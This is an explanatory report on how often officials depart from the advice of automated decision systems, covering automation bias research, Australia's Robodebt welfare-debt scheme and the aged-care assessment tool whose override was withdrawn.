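# Advisory AI systems that decide in practice: cases, and what human departure rates show

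## Advising and deciding: the terms and the measure

An advisory system is software whose output is, by law or policy, an input to a decision that a named human makes. Welfare agencies, courts, prisons, armies, insurers and hospitals run such systems. Some use machine-learning models fitted to past cases, while others add up points from a questionnaire or apply a single rule to a database. In some of these institutions the person almost always accepts what the software proposes, while in others people routinely set it aside.

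In two hypothetical offices, software proposes an outcome for each application and an official signs every decision. The official changes the proposal in 30 of 100 cases in the first office and in 1 of 200 in the second. Both offices may use the same forms, require the same signatures and operate under the same law.

### The departure rate

A departure is a case in which the human decides otherwise than the system advised. Many software products record it under the name "override". The departure rate is the number of departures divided by the number of all cases in which the system gave advice:

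departure rate = departures ÷ cases with advice

The rate is 30 ÷ 100, or 30 per cent, for the first office and 1 ÷ 200, or 0.5 per cent, for the second. If an agency reports 50 overrides a year but not the number of proposals, readers can't calculate a rate. The share of staff who have ever overridden the software is a different measure.

Both offices have a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each output before it takes effect, and in both the official has the same formal authority. They may differ in whether the advice is decisive in practice. Advice is decisive when the outcome would usually change if the advice changed, whoever signs the decision. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, gives a related definition of the rubber stamp as "approval invariant to content", a yes that would have come regardless, but adds that a one-word approval can also follow real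 deliberation. The second office's rate of 0.5 per cent is therefore consistent with either a rubber stamp or a careful official using software that is nearly always right.

### Corrections and mistaken departures

Some departures repair an error and others introduce one. The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong advice that the human corrects. A mistaken departure is a departure from advice that was right. The 30 departures in the first office could be 30 corrections, 30 good proposals that the official spoiled, or any mixture. For a yes-or-no question the relation is exact:

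departure rate = w × C + (1 − w) × M

Here w is the share of the advice that is wrong, C is the catch rate, and M is the share of right advice from which the official departs. The overall rate therefore rises when the software gets worse, when the official gets better at spotting errors, and when the official grows needlessly suspicious, and the rate alone does not show which of these happened. It is harder still to interpret when the decision is a sum of money or the length of a sentence, because the official can replace one wrong figure with another.

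An office needs only a record of proposals and decisions to compute a departure rate, but to compute a catch rate it must also find out which proposals were wrong, and many offices never do.

A group can also make one of the two errors less often without making the other less often. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment that compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the public, and it counted the following of wrong advice separately from the rejection of right advice. The rate of following wrong advice was 9.0 per cent among the public and 3.9 per cent among the cadets, but the cadets were not similarly more willing to follow right advice.

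Psychologists have a standard way to express the difference, signal detection theory, which separates how well an observer can tell two things apart from how readily the observer raises an objection. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies it to oversight, although the overseers in that study are language models. In the notation above,

sensitivity = z(C) − z(M)

criterion = −½ × [z(C) + z(M)]

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. Suppose one reviewer catches 84 per cent of wrong advice and departs from 16 per cent of right advice, while a colleague catches 50 per cent and departs mistakenly from about 2 per cent. Their sensitivity is the same, about 2. They differ in the criterion, which is about 0 for the first reviewer and about 1 for the colleague, who needs much stronger evidence before objecting. An office that wants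 a higher catch rate from that colleague can lower the threshold for objecting and accept more mistaken departures, or it can give the colleague better information and more time, which may raise sensitivity itself.

### What the person would have decided alone

A departure rate compares the final decision with the system's output. It leaves out the independent baseline, which is what the same person would have decided without seeing that output. An official who agrees with the software in 199 of 200 cases might have reached all 199 of those outcomes without it, or only 120.

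Experimenters have two ways to find the baseline, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses both. One is to ask each participant for a decision, show the advice, and ask again. The researchers then look only at the cases where the first answer disagreed with the advice and count how often the participant switched, separately for right and for wrong advice. The other is to compare people who receive advice with a control group who do not, and to express the change as a share of the change that was possible. If 60 per cent of unaided people get a question right and 80 per cent of advised people do, the advice has produced 20 of a possible 40 points, or half. (Readers who go to these works should watch the vocabulary: a "hit" in *Beyond AI advice* is the acceptance of right advice, and in *Beyond Accuracy* it is the rejection of wrong advice.)

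The first method also allows a strict test of undue influence. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with software, adopts the idea of counting "negative consultations" from an earlier review by Goddard and colleagues. These are cases in which erroneous output overturned a person's accurate first judgement. Ordinary office logs seldom allow this count because they record the proposal and the final decision but not the person's first answer.

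*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the general argument that the work of oversight wears down the abilities it requires. If that is right, a baseline taken from how staff decided before the software arrived will overstate what they could do without it now.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output and to discount or fail to look for evidence against it. The term comes from research on flight automation in the 1990s by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues, partly at NASA's Ames Research Center. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA from the end of that decade, divides the resulting errors into omissions, where people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, and commissions, where people follow a wrong directive despite contrary evidence or without checking. Her scenarios covered cars and nuclear power plants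 as well as aircraft.

In one of her experiments, eighty students flew a simplified flight simulation, half of them with a monitoring aid. The students with the aid knew that it was fallible and that their gauges were always accurate. Six of its directives contradicted the gauges, and students followed 3.92 of the six on average, a catch rate of about a third. On another six events the aid gave no prompt, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The group with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses in 100 events compared with 83.68, because most of the directives were right.

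In a second experiment, with 144 students, neither an order to verify every directive, nor the word "Verify" on the screen, nor a second crew member reduced the number of wrong directives that people followed. Explaining the two kinds of error reduced that number from 3.84 of six under ordinary training to 2.59, but had no effect on omissions. These figures come from students in a laboratory and do not carry over to officials or doctors. Alberdi et al. (2009) caution against the word "over-reliance", which suggests that the user simply trusts too much. They argue that several mechanisms produce the same errors and that more training does not address all of them.

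The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, is more guarded than the early work. It concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools and varies in size with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they had a more favourable view of AI. The same chapter lists limited access to real-world data on how people use these systems as a gap in the evidence.

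### Three arrangements behind one signature

The meaning of a low departure rate depends on what the human was able to do. In the simplest case, the rules allow the human to depart from the system's advice and the software makes it possible, but the human rarely does. The rate then describes the human's behaviour, whether the cause is agreement, habit or a heavy workload.

In other cases, a rule forbids the human to depart, or the human lacks the means. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists what intervention requires: the opportunity to stop, override or modify an output, the capability to do so, and the resources. It lists these alongside awareness of what the system is doing and of the risks. A screen without an override field removes the opportunity. A quota of two minutes a file removes the resources, even though the manual may still allow overrides, and it is then hard to distinguish a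 human who may not depart from one who does not. Where departure is completely prohibited, a departure rate of zero reflects the rule.

In the remaining arrangement, the organisation has removed the human, although by statute the decision still belongs to an official. The system's output takes effect unchanged, sometimes in a letter bearing an official's title. Such a system has no departure rate because nobody could depart from its output, so the absence of overrides does not show agreement.

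UK data protection law has special rules for significant decisions about a person that are solely automated. "Solely automated" means without meaningful human involvement, according to the law firm Wiggin's summary of the regulator's draft guidance. The human must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and must have the authority to change the outcome, according to a legal commentary for employers from Chambers. An official who must follow the system's advice does not meet that test. The case of an official who may depart from the advice but never does is less clear, because under the commentary the involvement must also be active and genuine. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO (2026)), reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

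### How strong the evidence is

Logged overrides are the best source for a departure rate because the software records both the advice and the decision for every case. However, staff may re-enter the data until the output suits them, without leaving an override in the log, and a trivial edit may count as an override. A logged approval is also weak evidence of quality, since recorded human acceptance does not by itself establish that the accepted item is correct (*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, 2026).

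Court records and audits can show more. An auditor who reworks a sample of files can identify wrong advice and estimate how often people caught it. Litigation produces sworn evidence and internal documents, but only about contested cases, which are rarely typical. Lumbroso recounts that judges in Virginia could follow or ignore a risk-based recommendation for an alternative to prison without giving reasons, as long as the sentence stayed within the guidelines. Economists later found patterns across thousands of sentences, but the aggregate data did not show why a judge made any single choice.

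Experiments are the only source in which researchers know for certain which advice was wrong, because they planted the errors, and can measure how participants decide without advice. Their weakness is that participants seldom face a backlog, a supervisor or a risk to their careers. Some researchers propose to narrow the gap between experiments and real work by periodically testing staff in the workplace with "reliance drills", which Bengio and colleagues list among the possible remedies.

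Testimony from anonymous insiders is the weakest evidence for a rate, but it is sometimes the only evidence, especially where an army or a company keeps its records closed. Insiders can describe instructions, working speed and the mood of an office, which no log contains. Their numbers are less reliable, because a witness who recalls approving nearly everything is giving an impression, not a count, and outsiders cannot check how typical that witness's desk was. Agreement between witnesses who spoke separately makes the account more credible, but the total number of cases, which is needed to calculate a rate, is still unknown.

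## Robodebt: welfare debts raised without the official's check

"Robodebt" is the popular name for a programme the Australian government used to reclaim welfare payments between 2015 and 2019. The Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, compared people's declared earnings with their tax records, and its software turned many of the differences into debts. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses, reported in July 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, a post on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), reprints the overview of the commission's report, which compares the programme with the earlier practice.

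### From 20,000 files a year to 20,000 letters a week

For years before Robodebt, the department had compared its records with those of the Australian Taxation Office, but a discrepancy only started a review. Staff selected about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer checked each file and contacted the recipient to look for a simple explanation. If there was none, the officer required the employer to supply exact payment details. The department could raise a debt only after these checks. The data match was fully advisory, because an officer could set it aside and had legal powers to find out whether it was right.

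Under Robodebt the department treated the tax figure as the primary evidence of income and acted on it even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it. After a limited release to about 1,000 people, it began sending 20,000 notices a week in September 2016, as many as the reviews it had previously done in a year. It did not keep up this pace for a full year. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) reports 220,439 reviews in that phase, about eleven weeks' worth at 20,000 a week. The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments over three financial years, about 289,000 a year, or some 14 times the old annual number.

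Officers had also already reviewed the strongest cases. The Commission thought that the 20,000 or so files they reviewed for each past year had probably yielded most of the money owed. A larger share of the remaining discrepancies was therefore likely to be innocent, so the share of wrong advice would have risen as the department pursued more cases.

The savings depended on taking staff out of the process. The government expected the package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and the department wanted to "reduce (and preferably obviate)" human involvement on its side. It deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Recipients now had to disprove the figure, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier, although the department's website had advised them to keep payslips for six months. Only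 about 40 per cent of people had made contact in the 2015 pilots.

### How averaging produced a debt

Benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax data gave a total for a longer period, often a whole financial year. The software filled the gap by income averaging:

averaged fortnightly income = total reported by the employer ÷ fortnights in the period

For example, a person earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, loses the job, and lives on benefits in the second half. The person's income is A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, and the person correctly declares nothing while on benefits. Averaging the year's income over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each, so the software would wrongly count A$1,000 of undeclared income in every benefit fortnight, A$13,000 in all.

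The debt followed from the income test. Suppose, with invented figures, that a benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. The supposed overpayment is then A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 over the half-year. The department's 10 per cent penalty raises the demand to A$6,435, although the correct debt is zero.

If the employer had reported the exact dates of the half-year's work, the software would have divided A$26,000 by 13 and found no discrepancy in the benefit half. But employers only had to report the financial year. Exact dates would not have helped casual workers, because their hours changed from one fortnight to the next. Faulty matching of employers' names sometimes counted the same earnings twice, which in this example would have doubled the averaged income to A$2,000 a fortnight.

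Replying to the department did not always protect people. The opening letter asked recipients to confirm the employer's name and the amount earned. The person in the example could truthfully confirm A$26,000, but the department gave no warning that it would then spread that total over the whole year.

### What staff could change in each phase

*Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, staff guidance from Services Australia, the department's successor, lists four versions of the programme. The review counts below come from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The dates are approximate and come partly from a private freedom-of-information request published on Right to Know. PAYG ("pay as you go") is the system under which employers withhold tax from wages and report those wages.

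| Phase | Approximate dates | Reviews | How an averaged figure became a debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAYG Manual Intervention Process | 2015 to mid-2016 | no count given | Staff applied it when the recipient did not respond |
| Online Compliance Intervention (OCI) | mid-2016 to February 2017 | 220,439 | Software applied it and sent the notice |
| Employment Income Confirmation (EIC) | February 2017 to September 2018 | 681,292 | Still the default, with more staff involved |
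| Check and Update Past Income (CUPI) | October 2018 to late 2019 | 247,459 | Still the default, with more staff involved |

In the manual phase, staff processed each case themselves, but if the recipient did not reply, the procedure was to raise a debt based on the tax data. No published count shows whether any officer refused to follow it.

The Commission found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during the OCI phase, in a passage quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). Managers told compliance officers to send members of the public back to the website, which the officers themselves found hard to use. No officer looked at a debt before the notice went out, so none could depart from the system's figure. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the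 OCI. The other 24 per cent can't be counted as departures by officials, because the online process was built to respond to what recipients entered.

A Senate committee's report, excerpted by barnoldlaw (2022), includes one person's recollection of a family's dealings with the agency over debt calls. According to that person, staff said that the computer was making the calls and that the calls "can't be overridden", and offered only to reduce the amount to repay. This account doesn't establish what the software allowed.

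In January 2017, after weeks of hostile press coverage, the department paused the OCI to fix its problems. The online system had failed so badly that the department then took on many short-term and agency staff to handle enquiries. BTW Media, a trade publication, also describes the later versions, EIC and CUPI, as having more staff involvement. The Commission's finding that no human intervened does not cover these versions, which account for about 81 per cent of the reviews in the table.

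The department kept using the averaged figure even with more staff. In April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, was still recommending that the department explain its use of averaged tax data more clearly. In November 2019 the minister announced that the department would stop raising debts solely on that basis. Until then, staff or software used averaging when a recipient supplied nothing better.

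Recipients' own documents often replaced the averaged income figures. In the later class action, about 202,000 of some 648,000 group members (31 per cent) had debts that the department had assessed largely from payslips, bank statements and other information they had provided, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). This is not a departure rate, because the procedure itself called for such evidence to replace the average and no official had to disagree with the software.

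### A system of rules with nobody to overrule it

Robodebt did not use artificial intelligence, though it often appears in discussions of it. Elea Wurth, a partner at the consultancy Deloitte who studied the technology for the Commission, found a "relatively basic" automation system that could not learn from its mistakes, as The New Daily (2023) reported. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Commission's description of business rules with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action". There was no model whose accuracy engineers could improve. The software divided correctly, but officials misinterpreted the result.

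*Automated decision-making*, a chapter of an Australian parliamentary inquiry report, distinguishes systems that make a decision from those that recommend one to a human. The Online Compliance Intervention (OCI) made decisions, so it has no departure rate of the usual kind.

Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* instead attributes the programme's survival partly to automation bias. It argues that many people recognised the flaws but did not challenge the output because people find uncertainty hard to tolerate. That may describe some staff in the later phases. It fits senior officials less well, because they had received written legal warnings about averaging, and investigators later found that two of them had deliberately misled others.

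IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission's conclusion that the automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". The technical faults support this. For example, the OCI sometimes deleted income details that people had already declared, which an officer with the old file open could have noticed. The manual phase complicates the finding, because the department raised debts on unconfirmed tax data even with staff present. In the A$26,000 example, a human who had to apply the average to everyone who did not respond would have produced the same false debt. The old compliance officers could do better mainly because they were allowed, and expected, to ask the employer.

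### Why an averaged figure could not prove a debt

Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 allows the department's secretary, its most senior official, to arrange for computer programs to make decisions under social security law, and treats those decisions as the secretary's own. A notice could therefore count in law as an official's decision even if no official had read it or looked at the case, but the section does not remove the need for evidence that a debt exists.

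The Social Security Act 1991 has applied its income tests to fortnightly income since July 2010. An average over a year does not show what someone earned in a particular fortnight unless the earnings were steady. The Federal Court's declaration of 2021 turns this into a test. A debt decision is invalid if all of the following hold:

- the person's benefit depended on fortnightly income;
- the government assumed that the person had earned more in a fortnight than he or she reported;
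- it relied solely on tax data, without evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant amount;
- it reached the assumption by averaging that data over a longer period.

The declaration does not rule out averaging where other evidence shows a constant wage. Under the old practice, officials had used averages in limited cases like this, often after the recipient agreed that the result matched their actual income.

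In 2017 a lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that officials could act on averaged income "as a last resort" when a recipient had been given the chance to provide information but had not. The advice cited no statute or case in support. Officials later told the Ombudsman that averaging was the best available evidence in such cases. That argument works only if a recipient's silence is some indication of what they earned. A recipient might be silent because the letter went to an old address, the employer had closed, or they thought their dealings with Centrelink were long over, and none of these reasons indicates what they earned in a given fortnight. The average was also not the best evidence available, because officials had powers to get exact figures from employers.

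Lawyers in the same department had reached the opposite view in 2014, before the programme began. In February 2015 officials told ministers the department had advised that the plan would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was needed.

### Tribunal members who departed from the figure

People who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. Tribunal members had rejected the averaged figure in approximately 29 decisions by 30 May 2017, according to the Federal Court of Australia. That is fewer than three for every 10,000 of the 99,404 averaged debts that the department had raised by that January. The ratio is weak evidence of how often members agreed with the department, because almost none of those debts came before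 them. The notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debt, so most recipients could not see what was wrong with it.

The department complied with each ruling in the individual case, usually by gathering other evidence, but kept averaging other people's income. The law required the secretary to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions. The department could appeal rulings it thought were wrong to the tribunal's higher tier, and its own arrangements required it to refer rulings that raised significant legal questions to the Department of Social Services. It did neither with these early rulings. The tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions, and the Commission noted that this made them easier to ignore.

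In mid-2018 the department did refer one ruling, in which the member had drawn on an article by Professor Carney, a former member of the tribunal. The Department of Social Services asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. In a draft received in August 2018, the firm advised that averaging tax data was not a permissible way to determine entitlement. Nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it.

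When a recipient named Masterton began a Federal Court case in 2019, government lawyers advised that averaging could not prove her debt. The department recalculated the debt to nil using other evidence, hoping to end the case before a judge ruled on the method. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser in court matters, also concluded that averaged data alone could not prove a debt. The government then settled a second case, *Amato*, and consented in November to a declaration that the debt was invalid. Justice Murphy, who heard the later class action, thought that much of the hardship would have been avoided if the government had heeded the tribunal or appealed against its decisions.

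### Refunds, settlements and corruption findings

The government announced in 2020 that it would refund debts raised wholly or partly through averaging and cancel those still unpaid. According to the Commission's overview, it refunded A$746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. In 2021 the court approved a class-action settlement of A$112 million, essentially interest on the money the government had wrongly held. Justice Murphy saw little evidence at the time that ministers and senior officials had known the programme was unlawful.

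The Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the class action's lawyers had never seen. Two group members used them to challenge the settlement. In June 2026 Justice Beach set aside the 2021 approval and accepted a new agreement, set out in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The government will pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the earlier A$112 million. Of the new amount, A$475 million is for compensation, A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million for legal costs. Claimants can take a fixed payment of A$1,750 or A$1,000, depending on their category, or ask for an individual assessment. The agreement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death.

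The Commission had referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose report *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), published in March, found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson, of the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Ombudsman's report that year concluded that the rules behind the software reflected the law, and ministers cited it for years afterwards. The investigators found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including the former minister Scott Morrison. They did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because the admissible evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

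### Why the counts of people differ

Published totals range from 381,000 to more than a million, mostly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 381,000 | People from whom the government recovered money on averaged debts |
| 433,000 | People against whom it raised averaged debts |
| 648,000 | Members of the 2021 class action, including about 202,000 who were not eligible for payment |
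| 1,149,190 | Reviews in the three phases after the manual one |

The two smallest figures differ because the government recovered nothing from 52,000 of the people who received an averaged debt. The largest figure is the total number of reviews, and one person could be reviewed for several financial years.

The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) estimates that about 450,000 people were affected. This figure may come from the 446,000 class members who remain after ineligible ones are removed. The 446,000 exceeds the 433,000 by about 13,000, possibly because it includes people whose averaged debts the department later recalculated. The government's 2023 figure of "more than 500,000 victims", in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, is higher than all of these. A count could reasonably include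 more people than the court's did, since someone who spent weeks finding old payslips to disprove a debt was also affected. About 125,000 people have registered for the 2026 settlement, a little over a quarter of the 446,000.

The sums vary for similar reasons. The court put the averaged debts at A$1.763 billion or more and the recoveries at about A$751 million, while *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee's 2022 report, gives A$1.73 billion and almost A$752 million. The New Daily puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Adding the court's A$1.763 billion to the two settlements gives almost exactly that, but about A$1 billion of that total would be debts that nobody paid. Refunds and settlements alone come to about A$1.4 billion.

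### What the Commission recommended

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. It said agencies that use them should offer a clear route to review, explain the process in plain language on their websites, and publish the business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit such systems. Neither recommendation would require an official to approve each output, although the Commission wrote elsewhere that a trustworthy system must have "human agency at its centre".

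Other recommendations dealt with the ignored rulings. Under them, Services Australia would identify tribunal decisions that raise significant legal questions and bring them to senior officials, and the tribunal's successor would publish them. The government accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle, and promised the legal framework. That framework also matters for the algorithm Australia later adopted in aged care.

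## Australia's aged-care assessment tool: an override that was withdrawn

Older Australians who want government-funded help at home first go through an assessment with the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire linked to an algorithm. Unlike in the automated phase of Robodebt, a trained assessor gathers the facts in every case and a named person issues every decision. But since 1 November 2025, the law has not allowed either of them to change the level of ongoing home support that the algorithm assigns.

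The tool originated in a different Royal Commission, on aged care, which in 2021 recommended replacing the two existing assessment processes with one. The health department had begun work on prototypes the year before.

### From the interview to the funding level

The assessor, usually a nurse or allied health professional, interviews the older person and enters answers about mobility, cognition and daily living. An assessment can take up to three hours if the person's needs are complex. Officials told a Senate inquiry that about 24 per cent take place by telephone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The tool includes 11 clinically validated tests, and the assessor uses those that fit the person.

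The algorithm then works through three layers, according to papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom-of-information law:

- the person's functional abilities;
- how well the help they already have meets their needs;
- "compounding factors", which make their care more complex than that of others with similar abilities and help.

The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers but not the regression equations (formulas fitted to data) behind the third. The output is a place in the Commonwealth Home Support Programme, one of eight levels of the Support at Home programme, or a finding that the person is not eligible for ongoing home support. The department says the tool is not artificial intelligence. *Aged care single assessment system*, a report by the national audit office (ANAO), likewise describes a rules-based algorithm.

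Level 1 is worth A$10,731 a year and level 8 A$78,106, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening* (April 2026). An error of one level changes the amount by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. A second algorithm sets the person's priority, which affects how long they wait. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June 2026, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

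A delegate with decision-making powers under the Aged Care Act 2024 then issues two decisions, one on access to funded services (section 65) and one on classification (section 78). The classification must follow the criteria in the Rules. Julia Atkinson, the department's assistant secretary for home support operations, told senators that the delegate was "a point of check and balance" who made sure that the assessor had filled in the tool properly. She said the assessor's own decision was to run the algorithm and confirm that the entries described the person accurately. On this account, people are responsible for the answers entered in the tool, and the algorithm alone determines the resulting funding.

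Assessors can also write notes in free-text fields, but the algorithm does not use them. The notes help the assessor write a support plan, which sets out how the person might use the funding. A danger that no scored question covers can therefore affect the plan but not the amount of funding.

### How assessors lost the override

Assessors could override the algorithm in an early trial in 2022. Flinders University oversaw the trial, a "living lab" in which assessors interviewed actors playing older people. According to HelloCare's *Algorithms overriding clinicians* (2025), workforce guidance from May 2025 still let assessors accept or adjust the result, and the software had a button for doing so.

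The department reversed this on 31 October 2025, the day before the new Act took effect. It sent assessment organisations a new edition of the manual that allowed overrides only to recommend short-term help, such as restorative care, end-of-life care or transition care, or to recommend residential care when the assessor was not also recommending ongoing home support. Assessors were not to use the button to move someone from, for example, level 3 to level 4 of Support at Home. The department's talking points for calls to the organisations said that assessors must accept the result for ongoing home support, and a prepared answer ruled out an exception for First Nations people.

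It is less clear when the government decided to withdraw the override. The Medical Republic reports that the decision came in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, about a year before the May 2025 guidance that still allowed overrides. But Greg Pugh, the official quoted on the timing, appears to have been answering a question about the choice to use an algorithm. On the override, he said only that the decision was "made by government". If the earlier date is right, the May 2025 guidance may have described the practice before the new Act. Officials were still exchanging example scenarios on 20 October 2025, eleven days before the new manual came out.

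The override button stayed in the software, and assessors had to give a reason for using it. The department planned to monitor its use from 1 November and to raise any use outside the guidance with the assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts. It promised a "supportive and educational approach". The organisations share five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion, so they had a commercial reason to keep their staff within the guidance.

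The talking points call the tool's output a "recommendation" but instruct assessors to accept it, so for ongoing home support the tool is advisory in name only. A departure rate near zero after November 2025 would measure compliance with that instruction. Results can still change without counting as an override. An assessor who thinks a level is too low can review and change the answers before the decision goes out, and a delegate who finds an error has 42 days to request a correction.

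### What the consultants were asked to judge

To reassure assessors who doubted the algorithm, the department told them that it was built on data from more than 22,000 assessments. The exact number was 22,002, all completed in a three-month trial that began in April 2023. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the data for the department and gave a narrower opinion than that assurance suggests.

Taylor Fry mainly assessed whether the data were fit for building a classification system that would run alongside human funding decisions in 2024–25. It did not review the model the department was building from the data. Its scope did not include judging whether the system would perform well enough to make funding decisions without a human. It said the possibility of keeping a human decision-maker was an important consideration in its opinion, and it thought it prudent to run such a system for a period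 without directly affecting funding.

The data also had gaps. Fewer than 3 per cent of participants (at most about 660 people) completed the depression scale or either of the two incontinence scales. The consultants thought this was probably because the others did not meet the criteria for those tests. Assessors used the cognition tests very little in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them of the tests' importance. That gap matters because much of the later criticism concerns dementia. HelloCare describes a woman with vascular dementia who needed care around the clock but whom the tool rated as having no impairment. An assessor with an override could have corrected that rating, though one account cannot show how common such errors are.

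### The override count

Neither the reported Senate evidence nor the released departmental papers include how often assessors changed the tool's results while they were free to do so, which would be the obvious evidence of its quality. Officials also could not tell the inquiry how many times delegates had challenged the algorithm's outcome.

A log of overrides would have been more useful than the departure rate alone. It would have shown whether assessors mostly raised or lowered the level, whether the changes clustered among people with dementia or a fast-moving illness, and whether some regions overrode far more than others. If assessors had to give reasons before November 2025, as they did afterwards, the department could also have separated errors in the algorithm from disagreements about policy. Since then, assessors who disagree with a home-support level have had to accept it, and the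 record does not show what they would have chosen. New cases therefore cannot be compared with independent human judgement unless the department runs a separate study in which assessors record their own view first.

### 989 requests for review

People who disagree with a classification can ask the department to reconsider it within 28 days of receiving the decision. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that the department received 989 requests between November 2025 and early June 2026, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25, or about ten times as many per month. Publicity and a new, unfamiliar programme may explain some of the increase, so decisions did not necessarily get worse by the same factor.

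The department had finalised 606 of the requests by early June.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not accounted for in the published breakdown | 65 |
| Total finalised | 606 |

Reviewers decided at least 224 requests on their merits and changed the result in 132 of them:

132 ÷ (92 + 132) = 59 per cent

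If the 65 unexplained requests were also decisions on the merits, the share could be anywhere from 46 to 68 per cent. Dividing by all finalised requests gives 22 per cent. Officials gave the Senate inquiry an earlier count, in which 24 of 181 finalised reviews, or 13 per cent, led to a different decision.

None of these is the tool's error rate, because the people who ask for a review are not a random sample. Suppose, with invented figures, that the tool produces 1,000 results, of which 60 give too little funding and 40 give too much. Nobody with too much funding asks for a review, but 20 of the 60 people with too little do, and so do 14 people whose result was right. If the reviewers make no mistakes, they change 20 of 34 decisions, or 59 per cent, although the tool was wrong in 10 per cent of cases. If 300 results were wrong and the same 34 people asked for a review, the share changed would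 still be 59 per cent.

The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, or about 117,000 in seven months at that pace. The 132 changed decisions would be about 0.1 per cent of those, but that share is also a poor measure of error, because many people who got too little may never have asked for a review. They often do not know how the scoring led to their result and may find an appeal exhausting. The published counts also do not separate mistakes in the algorithm from mistakes in the answers that the assessor entered.

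### The case for consistency

The government argues that removing the override makes outcomes fairer between applicants. Pugh told the Senate inquiry that under the old system people with similar clinical needs received vastly different outcomes depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, 20 to 25 per cent of the old Home Care Packages were approved at level four, the highest, but the share reached 60 per cent in some jurisdictions. He also pointed to A$4 billion in unspent package funds as a sign that some people had been given more than they needed.

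The gap between jurisdictions is stronger evidence than the unspent money. Differences in the age and health of local populations might explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. A direct test would compare two assessors' results for the same person. The unspent money is harder to interpret because people may not spend their funding when no provider can supply the service. The minister for aged care, Sam Rae, gave limited provider capacity as the main reason for underspending when critics raised a A$1.4 billion shortfall in the last financial year, according to HeadTopics.

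A fixed formula guarantees that identical answers lead to identical funding, but two assessors may still enter different answers for the same person, and the formula can give everyone with a certain condition the same wrong level. The April 2026 article in the Hindustan Times argues that a sound tool would rest on studies of what care people went on to receive and whether it worked. It found no public evidence of such studies; instead, experts estimated how much support each pattern of answers called for. The article also warns that the error rates of the 11 tests compound when the tool combines them. Random errors can also partly cancel out, so systematic errors, such as consistently underrating cognitive decline, are the more serious risk, and only data on outcomes could reveal them.

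### What the Ombudsman examined

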